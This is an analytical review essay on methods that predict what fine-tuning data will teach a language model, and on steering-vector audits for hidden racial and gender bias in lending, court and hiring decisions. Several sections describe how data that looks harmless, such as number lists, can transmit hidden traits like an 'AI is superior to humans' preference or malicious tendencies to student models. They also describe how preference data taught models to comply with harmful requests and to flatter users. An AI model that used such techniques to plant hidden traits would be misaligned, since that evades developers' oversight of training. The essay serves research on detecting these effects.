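The theorem doesn't fully explain the owl experiment. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it covers only the first training step and doesn't guarantee that later steps stay aligned. The theorem also assumes that the teacher's weights have moved, but a teacher with a system prompt has the same weights as the student.

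Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens after the first step. They used a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three extra, meaningless outputs. They trained the teacher on the digits, then trained the student to match only the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student recognised 55% of digits, compared with about 10% by chance. At 78% of steps, its updates pointed slightly in the direction that improves digit recognition. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the extra outputs just as well. The average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, so the improvement came from the accumulated effects of many weakly aligned updates.

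In language models, not every trait transfers. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) summarises work by Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), who traced the signal to "divergence tokens", the places in a text where teachers with different biases would write different tokens. At most positions, the preceding text tightly limits what comes next, but where several continuations are about equally likely, the system prompt can change which one the teacher writes.

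Blank and colleagues studied which animal preferences transfer to a student model trained on number sequences. For each of 16 animals, they subtracted the model's average hidden state under a neutral system prompt from its average under a prompt to love that animal. They then steered the untrained model with this vector. The better the steering worked, the more the preference transferred to the student (a rank correlation of 0.75 on one Qwen model). For four animals, including raccoons and frogs, steering had no effect and the preference didn't transfer at all. These results suggest that a system prompt works much like a fixed vector and that the student learns a similar one, which helps fill the gap left by the theorem.

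The main objection is that subliminal learning is fragile. With prompted teachers, Morgulis and Hewitt found meaningful transfer in only one of four models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect weakens or disappears when the student's system prompt differs between training and testing. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. Blank and colleagues saw no transfer in any of three models when they trained all the weights instead. Morgulis and Hewitt did get transfer when training all the weights, and in all four of their models, by steering the teacher with a vector instead of prompting it. So the limits of subliminal learning depend on whether the teacher is prompted or steered.

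Ordinary drift can also easily look like transfer. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned models on data with no intended preference and found that some of their animal preferences still rose and others fell. The more likely a model was to name an animal initially, the more that preference fluctuated, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in two settings. This may help explain why Qwen3-14B's strong initial preference for New York collapsed even after training on normal data.

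None of this applies to the safety datasets in the MDF study, because no teacher with a hidden preference wrote them. Training on those datasets showed more directly that ordinary-looking instructions can make a model less safe, though some of the effects were small.

### Whether the untrained model registers the trait

If a trait transfers only between models with the same weights, people and other models may be unable to detect it in the data. That would explain why GPT-4o found nothing in the preference datasets. MDF might still detect it, because it runs the data through the model that a developer plans to train. But the theorem concerns weight changes, and hidden states can lack a signal that those changes contain.

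Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Transfer became much stronger, though the noise itself barely changed the model's preferences. This suggests that the link between certain numbers and owls is largely an accident of one particular set of weights. Those numbers may therefore not produce activations like those produced by text about owls. That fits Hadley and Gultepe's failure to steer a model with the difference between its activations on biased and ordinary lists.

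The model's probabilities are more promising. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, give each training example a *preference gap*, computed without any training:

gap = log P(response | biased prompt) − average log P(response | neutral prompts)

The gap is positive if an instruction to love owls makes a list of numbers more probable. Lists from a biased teacher must have an average gap of at least zero, because the teacher sampled them from the distribution with the instruction. If the student starts as a copy of the teacher, the average gap is also at least zero when computed from the student's own probabilities.

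Liu and colleagues then compared the gap with how far training moved the student towards the trait, measured by the probabilities it gave to a fixed set of test answers. These are the correlations:

| Model and trait | One training step on one example | 200 steps on a group of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, malicious answers | 0.183 | 0.845 |
| Qwen, owls | 0.088 | 0.835 |
| Llama, malicious answers | 0.272 | 0.769 |
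| Llama, owls | 0.048 | 0.805 |

The gap predicts little for a single example but much more for a group of examples, partly because averaging removes noise. Each of these group correlations is based on only ten training runs. The gap also predicted behaviour less reliably than it predicted this internal measure. On Llama, students trained on malicious data with high gaps behaved much the same as those trained on malicious data with low gaps.

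So the untrained model does respond to the trait in the data, at least when a researcher knows which trait to ask about. But the gap sums small preferences for particular tokens over the whole response. MDF keeps only the hidden state at the last token, which may lack much of that evidence.

Blank and colleagues looked for the signal in the gradients. They ran an untrained model on number lists from a cat-loving teacher and on ordinary lists, and computed how training would push its hidden states in each case. The difference had a small but consistent component along the vector for the cat-loving system prompt. This is good evidence that the data contains a usable signal for that model, but the signal is in the gradient, which MDF doesn't compute.

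Madl's experiments show that a check before training can work in one setting and fail in another. In a digit-recognising network, comparing the student's first update with the change in the teacher's weights predicted transfer well, even on new kinds of noise images. In pretrained language models, a preference for a single word spread through overlaps between the output vectors of related words. This spread didn't depend on shared starting weights, so the check didn't measure it, and a low score would have been falsely reassuring. The check also requires the teacher's weights, which a developer with only the dataset wouldn't have.

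### Fine-tuning as a constant shift

There is a simple reason to expect fine-tuning to move every hidden state in a similar way. Suppose training changes one weight matrix by ΔW. An input z to that matrix then produces an extra output of ΔW z. Writing μ for the average input, this splits into two parts:

ΔW z = ΔW μ + ΔW (z − μ)

The first part is the same for every text, and it will usually be large because hidden states share a large common component, which makes μ large. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) develops a more general equivalence between changing weights and shifting activations, but notes that it holds only to first order and may fail for large changes.

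Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, measured the constant part in 18 language models fine-tuned with LoRA. Across 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks, the shift for each input had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with the mean shift. They then kept only the constant part of the update, or removed it, and measured how much of the gain from fine-tuning survived:

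| What the models learned | Constant part only | Constant part removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and knowledge tasks | 85% | 61% |
| A language, persona or format | 88% | 33% |
| A rule to apply to the input, such as copying it | 92% | 57% |
| An arbitrary code or lookup table | 74% | 26% |

For a persona or format, most of the gain depends on the constant part, but for the tasks, either part alone can produce most of it. Gröger and colleagues also trained one vector per layer and added it at every position, which is the same form of intervention as MDF. With these vectors, average accuracy on the tasks was 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the original models. Adding fixed vectors can therefore improve accuracy about as much as fine-tuning, though these vectors were trained rather than computed by averaging hidden states.

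The high cosine similarities result mostly from the large common component rather than from training. LoRA updates with random weights also moved the inputs in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.84 on the tasks. However, the direction itself depends on training. The constant part of a trained LoRA had a cosine similarity of 0.64 with the separately trained vectors, compared with 0.06 for a random LoRA.

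That direction can reveal what a model was trained on. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known property. Some had been trained on false facts about baking, others to give risky financial advice, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. The team ran each model and its original version on 10,000 ordinary web texts unrelated to the training topic, then averaged the difference between their hidden states at each of the first five tokens.

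They then added these differences to the fine-tuned model's hidden states. When they asked the cat-loving model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer included a "cozy cat coffee". To measure how informative the differences were, they gave the results to GPT-5 and asked it to identify what each model was trained on. With five questions to the models, GPT-5 identified the broad training objective for 91% of them. Without the activation differences, it identified only 39%, even with 50 questions.

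Minder and colleagues also tested whether the fine-tuned models used this direction. They replaced each hidden state's component along it with the component from the original model. This worsened predictions on the fine-tuning data, while comparable directions taken from ordinary text had almost no effect. On ordinary text, the same replacement improved the predictions of two of the three models. Minder and colleagues conclude that the constant shift is a form of overfitting, because when every training example shares a topic, a model can lower its loss by always favouring that topic.

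This explanation limits how far the premise applies. When they mixed equal amounts of ordinary text and fine-tuning data, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the topic. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no trace. The training method also matters. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that regenerating the training data with a different process made a trained-in behaviour consistently harder to read from a model. Each of Gröger and colleagues' models also learned only one task, so neither study shows that a large, varied dataset produces a constant shift that reveals the side effects of training on it.

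Part of the shift is common to fine-tuning on different datasets. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model separately for each of 24 traits and compared the resulting directions. A shared axis accounted for about half the length of each direction. No two directions were opposed, even for traits that are opposites in behaviour. A vector could therefore resemble the effect of training on a particular dataset just by resembling the effect of fine-tuning in general.

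### Recovering a vector from numbers

Morgulis and Hewitt tested how much can be learned about a steering vector from numbers written by a model steered with it. They trained a vector to make a model produce a target, such as "owl" or the sentence "AI is superior to humans". They steered a teacher model with this vector while it wrote lists of numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on the lists. The student's hidden states shifted in the direction of the teacher's vector. When they steered later layers of the teacher, the student's shift also peaked in later layers. Subtracting the vector from the teacher's activations instead of adding it generally reversed the shift.

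They also tried to recover the vector without fine-tuning the student. They froze its weights and trained a single vector to make the teacher's number lists more probable. These are its cosine similarities with the original vector, where lists from an unsteered teacher gave values near zero:

| Model | Average over nine animals | Lowest animal | Highest animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
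| Phi-3 mini | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

The results varied more for whole sentences. On Qwen, similarity was 0.97 for "AI is superior to humans" but only 0.16 for a sentence about the end of the world. Morgulis and Hewitt then added the recovered vectors to the model at various strengths and asked GPT-4o to name each hidden target from the model's answers to neutral questions such as "Who are you?". Its guesses were often close, so the data could reveal a trait that nobody had named in advance.

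This is the best evidence that a dataset can determine a direction for a model that hasn't trained on it. But the teacher's bias was a single vector, and the recovery method assumed a vector of the same form. In early trials, recovery failed when the teacher's bias came from a system prompt, as it did in the panda data for MDF. Recovery also took ten passes of optimisation over 10,000 examples, so its success doesn't show that averaging hidden states would find the same vector.

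### Whether the shift resembles the data's average

Wang and colleagues support MDF with logit-lens readings and the behaviour of steered models. Neither kind of evidence compares the dataset mean with the shift that fine-tuning produces, so the support for the last premise is indirect.

There is a theoretical reason to doubt it. Training pushes a model towards its data only where the data differs from what the model already predicts. Suppose that at some point in a list, a model gives "7" and "8" a probability of 0.5 each, while the data has "7" in 60% of cases. Ignoring the rescaling before the output, the average push on the final hidden state is

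(0.6 − 0.5) · u(7) + (0.4 − 0.5) · u(8) = 0.1 · (u(7) − u(8))

where u(7) and u(8) are the two tokens' columns in the unembedding matrix. If the data had "7" in exactly half the cases, the push would be zero.

If a model writes the whole dataset itself, with no special instructions, and then trains on it, the average push is zero everywhere, so training doesn't change the model apart from random sampling effects. But the dataset's mean activation is still as large as for any other text, and adding it could change the model's answers. Without a baseline, MDF can therefore predict an effect when training on the data has none.

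Another reason for doubt comes from in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Gröger and colleagues found that the average shift from reading such examples was nearly at right angles to the average shift from LoRA training. Reading and training can evidently move a model in different directions even when the resulting behaviour is similar. This matters for MDF because its vector also comes from reading the data, though it isn't a shift of this kind.

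### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) use a more selective average in *Persona Vectors*. A persona vector is a contrast vector for a trait such as sycophancy. To build one, they instruct a model to show the trait in some answers and avoid it in others. To predict what a dataset will teach, they compare its answers with the answers the model itself would give to the same prompts:

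score = average of [h(dataset's answer) − h(model's own answer)] · v

where v is the persona vector, scaled to length 1. A positive score predicts that training will strengthen the trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues report that such scores predict how far a trait shifts after fine-tuning.

The score subtracts the average activation of the model's own answers, which gives it a baseline that MDF lacks. Suppose a dataset's answers have an average component of 0.3 along the sycophancy vector. If the model's own answers also average 0.3, the score is zero, because the data is no more sycophantic than the model. If they average 0.1, the score is 0.2. MDF would add the same component along the sycophancy vector in both cases.

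The method depends on the persona vector meaning the same thing before and after training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports this for one model family, since vectors from early in the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B still steered the finished model. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) relies on the same assumption, because it computes trait directions once, before fine-tuning, and measures the model's position along them at successive points in training.

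Persona vectors require someone to name the trait first. MDF's vector can be computed without naming a trait, although its test questions still depend on choosing one. Persona vectors may also miss subliminal data. If biased number lists don't move hidden states towards the trait, as Hadley and Gultepe's result suggests, the score will be close to zero whatever the student later learns. Persona vectors are better suited to data whose answers visibly show a little of the trait.

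### Comparing preferred and rejected answers

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on preference data, in which each example has a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt. It makes the preferred answers more probable relative to the rejected ones. *Predictive Data Debugging*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, says that its method predicts which behaviours a preference dataset will strengthen or weaken through DPO, with an R² of 0.9 "against what the model actually learns". An R² of 1 would mean that the predictions account for all the variation in the outcomes.

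In the accompanying paper, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues run the preferred and rejected answers through a model and use a sparse autoencoder to break the hidden states into concepts. They then use statistical tests to find concepts that are more common in one set of answers than the other. These concepts are candidates for what the model will learn, and the researchers can trace each one to particular examples.

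Goodfire mostly used Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with models from 8 to 70 billion parameters. DPO on this data made models more likely to answer harmful requests. Using the method, Goodfire traced this effect to examples in which the preferred answer accepted a fictional framing and the rejected one was a refusal. Goodfire also found that training increased flattery in replies to nonsensical physics questions, which a general sycophancy test had not detected.

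To test the method, the researchers planted known traits in the training data, including a habit of mentioning goblins. The trained model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses. The method identified the cause and removed it, but planted traits are probably easier to find than natural ones.

Goodfire's design has an advantage over MDF because each rejected answer is a matched comparison for the preferred one, and DPO trains on the same difference that the method measures. It also doesn't require anyone to name the behaviour beforehand, though the sparse autoencoder has to contain the relevant concept. But most fine-tuning data has no rejected answers. The R² of 0.9 is Goodfire's own figure for a product it sells, and the announcement doesn't break it down by behaviour or compare it with a simple baseline. If a few behaviours changed far more than the rest, a method could reach a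 high R² by predicting only those well.

### The missing comparison

The first and third premises have good support within limits. Harmless-looking data can carry a trait, although subliminal transfer depends heavily on the model and the training set-up. Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset shifts hidden states along a roughly constant direction. The second premise has partial support. An untrained model's probabilities and gradients respond to a trait that a researcher has named, but its average hidden state shows little sign of the trait. The last premise has the weakest support, and MDF depends on it most.

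A direct test would fine-tune one copy of a model on the dataset and another on matched normal data. Researchers would record how far each copy's hidden states had moved on neutral prompts and subtract one shift from the other. The subtraction matters because half of a raw shift can be generic drift, which almost any dataset would produce. They could then measure the cosine similarity between what remains and the vectors that each method computes before training:

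| Method | What it measures | What it subtracts |
|---|---|---|
| MDF | Hidden states of the training texts | Nothing |
| MDF with a baseline | Hidden states of the training texts | Hidden states of matched normal texts |
| Persona-style comparison | Hidden states of the dataset's answers | Hidden states of the model's own answers |
| Gradient | The push that the dataset gives to hidden states | The push that normal data gives |

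The researchers should also add the measured shift to the untrained model. If that shift reproduces only a third of the change in behaviour, a vector estimated from the data is unlikely to do much better. In a version of this check by Blank and colleagues, adding the shift they measured in the student had a smaller effect on Qwen's preference for cats than fine-tuning did.

The test should include mixed datasets, since Minder and colleagues found that the constant shift fades with such data. It could also distinguish between two explanations for MDF's successes. If the dataset mean predicts behaviour but doesn't resemble the measured shift, MDF is probably measuring how easily any disturbance changes the model's preferences, not what the model would learn from the data.

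## Bringing out hidden bias in decisions about people

Unlike MDF, an audit for hidden bias starts from a finished model and a concept the auditor chooses, such as race or gender. The auditor steers the model with a vector for that concept and checks whether its decisions about people change.

### Stereotypes in Llama 2

Lu and Rimsky (2024), in *Investigating Bias Representations in Llama 2 Chat via Activation Steering*, reasoned that if a small perturbation makes a model behave badly, the model isn't robust and may behave the same way on some ordinary inputs. A model whose bias is easy to elicit may therefore be unfit for sensitive uses.

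One study tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with contrast vectors for gender, racial and religious bias. The vectors came from pairs of multiple-choice prompts, one with a stereotyped answer and one with an anti-stereotyped answer. The model had to complete sentences such as "The Black man worked as a". Without steering, it gave stereotyped answers about gender and refused to complete the sentences about race and religion.

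Adding the bias vectors made the model refuse everything, including the gender sentences it had answered before. Much larger coefficients didn't help. Lu and Rimsky got biased answers only when they also subtracted a vector for refusal. When they added the race vector and subtracted the refusal vector, the model wrote that the Muslim man "worked as a terrorist on a plane". Subtracting the refusal vector alone produced bland answers such as "doctor, lawyer, or engineer", so the bias vector did contribute to the bias.

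This is weak support for the premise, because Lu and Rimsky had to switch off the model's refusals to bring out the bias, which is more than a small perturbation, and their evidence is a handful of sample completions. The vectors' effects also didn't match their labels well. With the gender vector added and the refusal vector subtracted, the model's completions made both the woman and the man doctors, while the race vector made the woman a teacher and the man a software engineer at Google. The gender and race vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 in the chat model, much higher than in the version without chat training. Lu and Rimsky suggest that chat training led the model to group different biases together as topics to refuse.

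A vector labelled "bias" can therefore mainly change whether a model answers. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, measured this on BBQ, a standard set of multiple-choice questions about people. Some of its questions don't contain enough information to answer, so the correct choice is "unknown". On these, the bias score is

score = (share of questions where the model names a group) × (2p − 1)

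where p is the share of those answers that fit the stereotype. If a model names a group 90% of the time and p is 0.6, the score is 0.18. If steering halves the number of answers, the score drops to 0.09, although the model's preference between the groups hasn't changed.

On Qwen2.5-7B, steering against bias lowered this score in all 11 categories, such as age, religion and nationality. On questions that do contain the answer, where the score ignores "unknown" responses, it fell in only 8. For age, steering cut the share of unanswerable questions the model answered from 98% to 65%, while its bias on the answerable ones rose slightly. A random vector of the same length changed almost nothing, so the effect was specific to the steering vector. But much of it came from the model answering less often rather than from a change in bias. In Llama-3.2-3B, by contrast, steering changed the preference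 itself and barely changed the answer rate.

### Matched mortgage applications

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Bank of England researchers Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) report the most detailed test of a model that looks fair. They wrote 1,500 pairs of fictional mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among white Americans. They asked Gemma-3-12B, Google's 48-layer instruction-tuned model, to answer "A" to approve or "B" to deny.

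The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. The two decisions differed in 22 pairs, 12 favouring the white name and 10 the Black name, which is well within what chance would produce (p = 0.83). The model also approved more applicants with higher credit scores, so it was using the financial information.

For each layer, Tripathy and Buckmann built a race vector, a contrast vector pointing from the applications with white names to those with Black names. The vector's length grew from near zero in the first layer to about 1,200 just before the last layer, where it dropped to about 8.

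They then took 100 pairs and steered the 32 applications with white names that the model had approved. Adding 40 times the race vector at layers 18 to 24 turned almost all 32 approvals into denials, while steering in early or late layers had little effect. The late-layer vectors were the longest, so Tripathy and Buckmann tested whether those differences were just noise by adding the vectors at layer 24. These vectors had a stronger effect there than layer 24's own. The vector from layer 46 reversed every approval at a strength of 10.

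As a placebo test, the researchers built vectors from pairs of names from the same racial group. These vectors were much shorter and reversed far fewer approvals. They conclude that Gemma retains a racial signal and amplifies it through the layers but suppresses its influence on the decision, so an audit of outputs alone would miss it.

Two other models also treated the groups equally. In Qwen2.5-14B, the race vector again changed decisions, but it did so most easily for applicants with Black names and in later layers than in Gemma. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering did not reliably reverse any decisions. At the layers where steering had an effect, the model gave "A" and "B" a combined probability below 0.5, so it was no longer following its instructions. The researchers' program accepts only those two letters, so it records a decision even when the model is badly disrupted.

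Tripathy and Buckmann also used sparse autoencoders at four of Gemma's layers to look for features that represent race. They ranked the features by how much their activity differed with the applicant's race, after controlling for the financial details, and found none that represented race. They suggest that the information is spread over many features or that their autoencoders, with about 16,000 features, were too small. The vector might also represent something about the names other than race.

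### What the mortgage experiment supports

The race vector was about 1% as long as a typical hidden state, both at layer 24 and at layer 46, so adding it at 40 times its length shifts the state by about 40% of the state's length. A strength of 1 would be enough to turn the average state for a white name into the average state for a Black name, but the smallest strength Tripathy and Buckmann used was 5. Changing the name in the matched applications had already shifted the hidden states by about as much as a strength of 1, on average, and made no overall difference to approvals.

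The amplification is also less striking because the race vector stayed at about 1% of the size of the hidden state. Both grew between layers 24 and 46, but later layers normalise the hidden state, so only the vector's relative size affects them.

Tripathy and Buckmann interpret the drop from 1,200 to 8 in the last layer as a final safeguard, but it may be an artefact. The software library they used normally returns the last layer's state after the final normalisation, which shrinks the whole state. The cosine similarity between paired applications dipped in the last layer, so the states had moved further apart relative to their size.

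The vectors also differ in length, and the study's steering formula multiplies each one by α without first scaling them to a common length. Suppose the layer-24 vector has a length of 200. At α = 40 it adds a push of 8,000, while the layer-46 vector adds 12,000 at α = 10. The smaller α needed at layer 46 would then be no evidence about that vector's content. The placebo vectors are short, so they are weak at any given α. The placebos do show that names differ more consistently between the racial groups than within them. To show that the race vector is more potent than the placebos, the researchers would have to compare them at equal lengths.

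Adding the race vector changed decisions at layer 24 but not at layer 46, although the vector was about 1% of the size of the hidden state at both layers. The relative size of the edit therefore doesn't fully explain its effect. The middle layers are more sensitive to the edit, possibly because the model has largely settled the decision by the later layers.

The near-total reversal was also one-sided. Steering turned approvals into denials but hardly ever turned denials into approvals, whichever way the researchers pushed. They interpret this as an asymmetric bias, but there are at least three other explanations:

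- **Disturbance.** A model that can no longer read the finances properly may fall back on denial, its answer in 73% of cases.
- **Distance from the threshold.** Suppose approved applications score 1 above the threshold on average and denied ones 4 below it. A push of 2 in either direction would then reverse many approvals and few denials, even if the model responds to both pushes equally.
- **The answer format.** "B" always meant denial, so a vector that favours that letter would look like a bias against applicants. Such preferences exist, since the version of Gemma without instruction training answered "A" to every application. A push towards refusal, as in Llama 2, might also come out as a denial when refusing isn't an option.

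The most informative comparison is with approved applicants who have Black names. If the race vector carries a prejudice against Black applicants, pushing these applicants' activations towards the white average should leave them approved. If the cause is disturbance, they should become denials too. Tripathy and Buckmann say in their introduction that reversing both the group and the direction markedly weakens the effect, which favours the racial explanation. But in their results section they give no rate for these applicants, and they describe the appendix graph that apparently shows them as a graph of denied applications. In their discussion, they compare approved white applicants with denied Black ones, which mixes the effect of race with the effect of the starting decision.

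Reporting the change in the gap between the "A" and "B" scores, rather than the number of reversals, would remove the threshold problem. Swapping the meanings of the letters in half of the prompts would control for the answer format.

### A sensitivity audit with scaled doses

The 2026 audit by Cyberey and colleagues avoids such large doses by scaling the vector to ordinary text. They divide an audit into six steps, here applied to a bank that uses a model to rate loan applicants:

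1. Describe the setting: who uses the model, what goes in and what comes out.
2. State a requirement, for example that gender must not affect the rating.
3. Write test inputs that resemble real applications.
4. Extract a gender vector from separate texts.
5. Remove explicit mentions of gender from the applications, steer from masculine to feminine, and record the ratings.
6. Check whether the sensitivity score, the slope of the ratings against steering strength, is close enough to zero for the model to pass.

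The auditor has to decide what counts as close enough. The framework also covers factors that should affect a model's decisions, such as grades in college admissions.

The team tried the method on four simulated tasks: predicting court verdicts and sentences from how a defendant speaks, rating credit risk, admitting students, and answering medical exam questions. They compared the method's sensitivity scores with the results of ordinary input tests, which change the gender, race, name or dialect in the text. On the admissions and medical tasks, differences were below one percentage point with both methods for most models. The vectors therefore don't change every decision, which is useful evidence that they don't just disturb the model in general.

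The methods gave different results on credit. The table shows the gender gap in "bad credit" predictions in percentage points. Negative numbers mean the model rated women as better risks than men.

| Model | Steering | Gender stated | Names almost exclusive to one sex | Names at least 90% one sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.1 | −0.7 | −4.3 | −1.3 |
| Ministral 8B | −2.4 | −1.2 | −2.9 | −1.0 |
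| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.2 | −1.3 or −1.8 | −0.9 | −1.0 |
| Finance version of Llama 3 8B | −3.7 | +1.1 | −1.8 | −0.4 |

Two of the study's tables give different results for Qwen when gender is stated. The steering scores also aren't quite on the same scale as the others, because they give the change for one unit of strength, while the full range from masculine to feminine is two units.

When gender was stated, Llama's gap was below one point, but steering gave a score above five. Cyberey and colleagues used first names to check whether this larger figure reflects a real risk. They took the names from US birth records, calculated the share of babies with each name who were girls, and inserted the names into 1,000 credit profiles that didn't mention gender. A name's position along the gender vector correlated with its share of girls at 0.70 to 0.82. In all four models, more feminine names led to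 fewer "bad credit" predictions, which matched the direction of the steering effect. Stating gender had suggested the opposite bias in the finance model, so steering correctly predicted the direction of that model's response to names.

This is good evidence that an internal test can find something an input test misses. The agreement on size is less convincing. Llama's gap more than tripled when the team narrowed the list from names whose bearers are at least 90% one sex to names almost exclusive to one sex. The exclusive names signal gender only slightly more strongly, so they may also differ in rarity or ethnic association. Qwen's gap shrank slightly with the same change.

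The choice of names also affects how well steering predicts which models are most biased. Across the four models, the rank correlation between the steering score and the gap for nearly exclusive names is 0.8. With the broader set of names, it drops to 0.2. Four models are too few to give either figure much weight.

The team also checked whether steering disrupts the use of legitimate information. They calculated each factor's first-order Sobol' index, which is the share of the variation in ratings that the factor explains by itself. For Llama, credit history had an index of 0.33 without any mention of gender and 0.34 under steering. Across the leading factors in all the models, steering changed the index by at most 0.01, stating the gender changed it by at most 0.02, and adding names changed it by at most 0.07.

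So steering barely changed how the model weighed the finances. The mortgage study didn't test this. But the check can't confirm that the vector represents gender, because any vector that raised every applicant's predicted risk by the same amount would leave all the indices unchanged.

The court task is harder to interpret. The model received only the defendant's statement, in either African American English or standard American English, and decided whether to convict. In a variant, the prompt also stated the defendant's race. Cyberey and colleagues steered with two race vectors, one made from texts in the two dialects and one from texts that people wrote to express a racial identity. The table shows the conviction rate for Black defendants minus the rate for white defendants, in percentage points.

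| Model | Dialect | Race stated | Steering, dialect vector | Steering, identity vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.4 | −14.4 | +3.2 | +2.7 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.3 | −7.8 | +6.6 | +6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.9 | −6.4 | +2.3 | +1.8 |
| Saul 7B, a legal model | +2.9 | −14.7 | +19.7 | +4.6 |

When the prompt stated the defendant's race, all four models convicted Black defendants less often, but steering towards the Black end raised convictions in all four. Both steering vectors shifted decisions in the same direction, which Cyberey and colleagues count in favour of their method. They note that the models often associated a sentence with a different racial group from the one it was labelled with, which could explain why the two input tests disagree. Alternatively, a model may overcorrect when it recognises a question about race, and steering may bypass that correction. Both results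 would then be real, and the one that matters would depend on whether the bank or court using the model gives it names, accents or explicit statements of race.

### AI judges with a visible bias

The bias in these audits was small or inconsistent before steering. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a bias that was plainly visible without steering, in language models used as judges. Developers often use such judges to score other models' answers. The researchers added cues that shouldn't affect the score, such as a note that 87% of reviewers found the answer unhelpful, or that its author belonged to a disliked group. On a scale from 1 to 10, the reviewer note lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average score for the same answers from 5.84 to 4.28, and the note about the author lowered it to 4.90. Reviewers' complaints are arguably legitimate evidence about an answer, but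 it is harder to defend marking an answer down for its author's identity.

To build the vectors, the team compared the judge's hidden states with and without a cue, using cases where the cue had changed the score by at least two points. They then added a vector to hidden states for clean answers. This table shows how far the distribution of scores moved, in points, for three of the negative cues:

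| Cue | Cue written in the text | Its own vector | Vectors of other cues | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers disliked the answer | 1.66 | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Author from a disliked group | 1.45 | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Answer is unrefined | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

The team added the random vectors at the same layer and gave them the same length, so this comparison avoids the mortgage study's dose problem. Each cue's vector moved the scores at least six times as far as the average random vector. Vectors from other cues had roughly 40% of the effect of the cue's own vector, so part of each vector is common to several cues. That part may simply lower scores, since the researchers selected examples in which the score had changed. The team added all three cue vectors at layer 31 of 32, where very little processing remains before the model picks a number.

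The vectors moved scores about twice as far as the written cues did, because the team searched for the α with the largest effect that still left at least 93% of the outputs valid and kept the answers in roughly the same order. The experiment shows how far the vectors can move scores, but the written cues are a better measure of how biased the judge is in practice.

Xu and colleagues also subtracted the vectors from the hidden states for answers that contained a real cue. For the three cues they tested this way, subtraction brought the scores 52% to 62% closer to the originals. Showing that this removes bias would also require subtracting the vectors from the hidden states for answers with no cue. If those answers' scores rose as much, the edit would only be raising the judge's scores in general.

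Xu and colleagues claim only "interventional sufficiency", meaning that adding the vector is enough to produce biased scores. They note that patching experiments would have to test separately whether this is the only way, or the usual way, the judge becomes biased. Tripathy and Buckmann's edits support, at most, a similar claim about Gemma, with weaker controls and no visible bias to compare against.

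### Does a bias that appears only under editing matter?

A model can pass a bias test and still discriminate in conditions that the test didn't cover. The best evidence for this comes from *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). The researchers gave models real résumés under names associated with different races and genders, and instructed the models not to discriminate. In a simple set-up, the racial gaps in how often the open models recommended an interview were under about 2 percentage points. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

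Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Models also inferred race from membership of a college's alumni network and favoured candidates from historically Black colleges.

In the open models, Karvonen and Marks built race and gender vectors from a separate set of artificial examples. At every layer, they moved each state's component along these vectors to the midpoint between the two groups. This usually reduced the gaps to under 1 point and always to under 2.5. It also worked on the college cue, even though the race vector came from other examples. Unlike adding 40 times a race vector, this edit removes a signal already present at its normal strength, so the result is fairly strong evidence that the models used that signal in their unedited decisions.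 However, the edit also lowered Gemma-3-12B's score on a general knowledge test by 3.7 points, so its effects weren't limited to bias.

The gaps that appeared, however, favoured Black and female candidates in every model, including Gemma-3-12B, which had denied mortgages when Tripathy and Buckmann pushed it towards the Black average. These results don't contradict each other, because hiring and lending are different decisions, but an employer who relied on the mortgage experiment would have wrongly expected discrimination against Black candidates. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) also found that language models favour female and Black candidates, while penalising disabled ones. It attributes the pattern partly to how alignment training, which teaches a model to behave acceptably, changes the model's internal representation of these groups.

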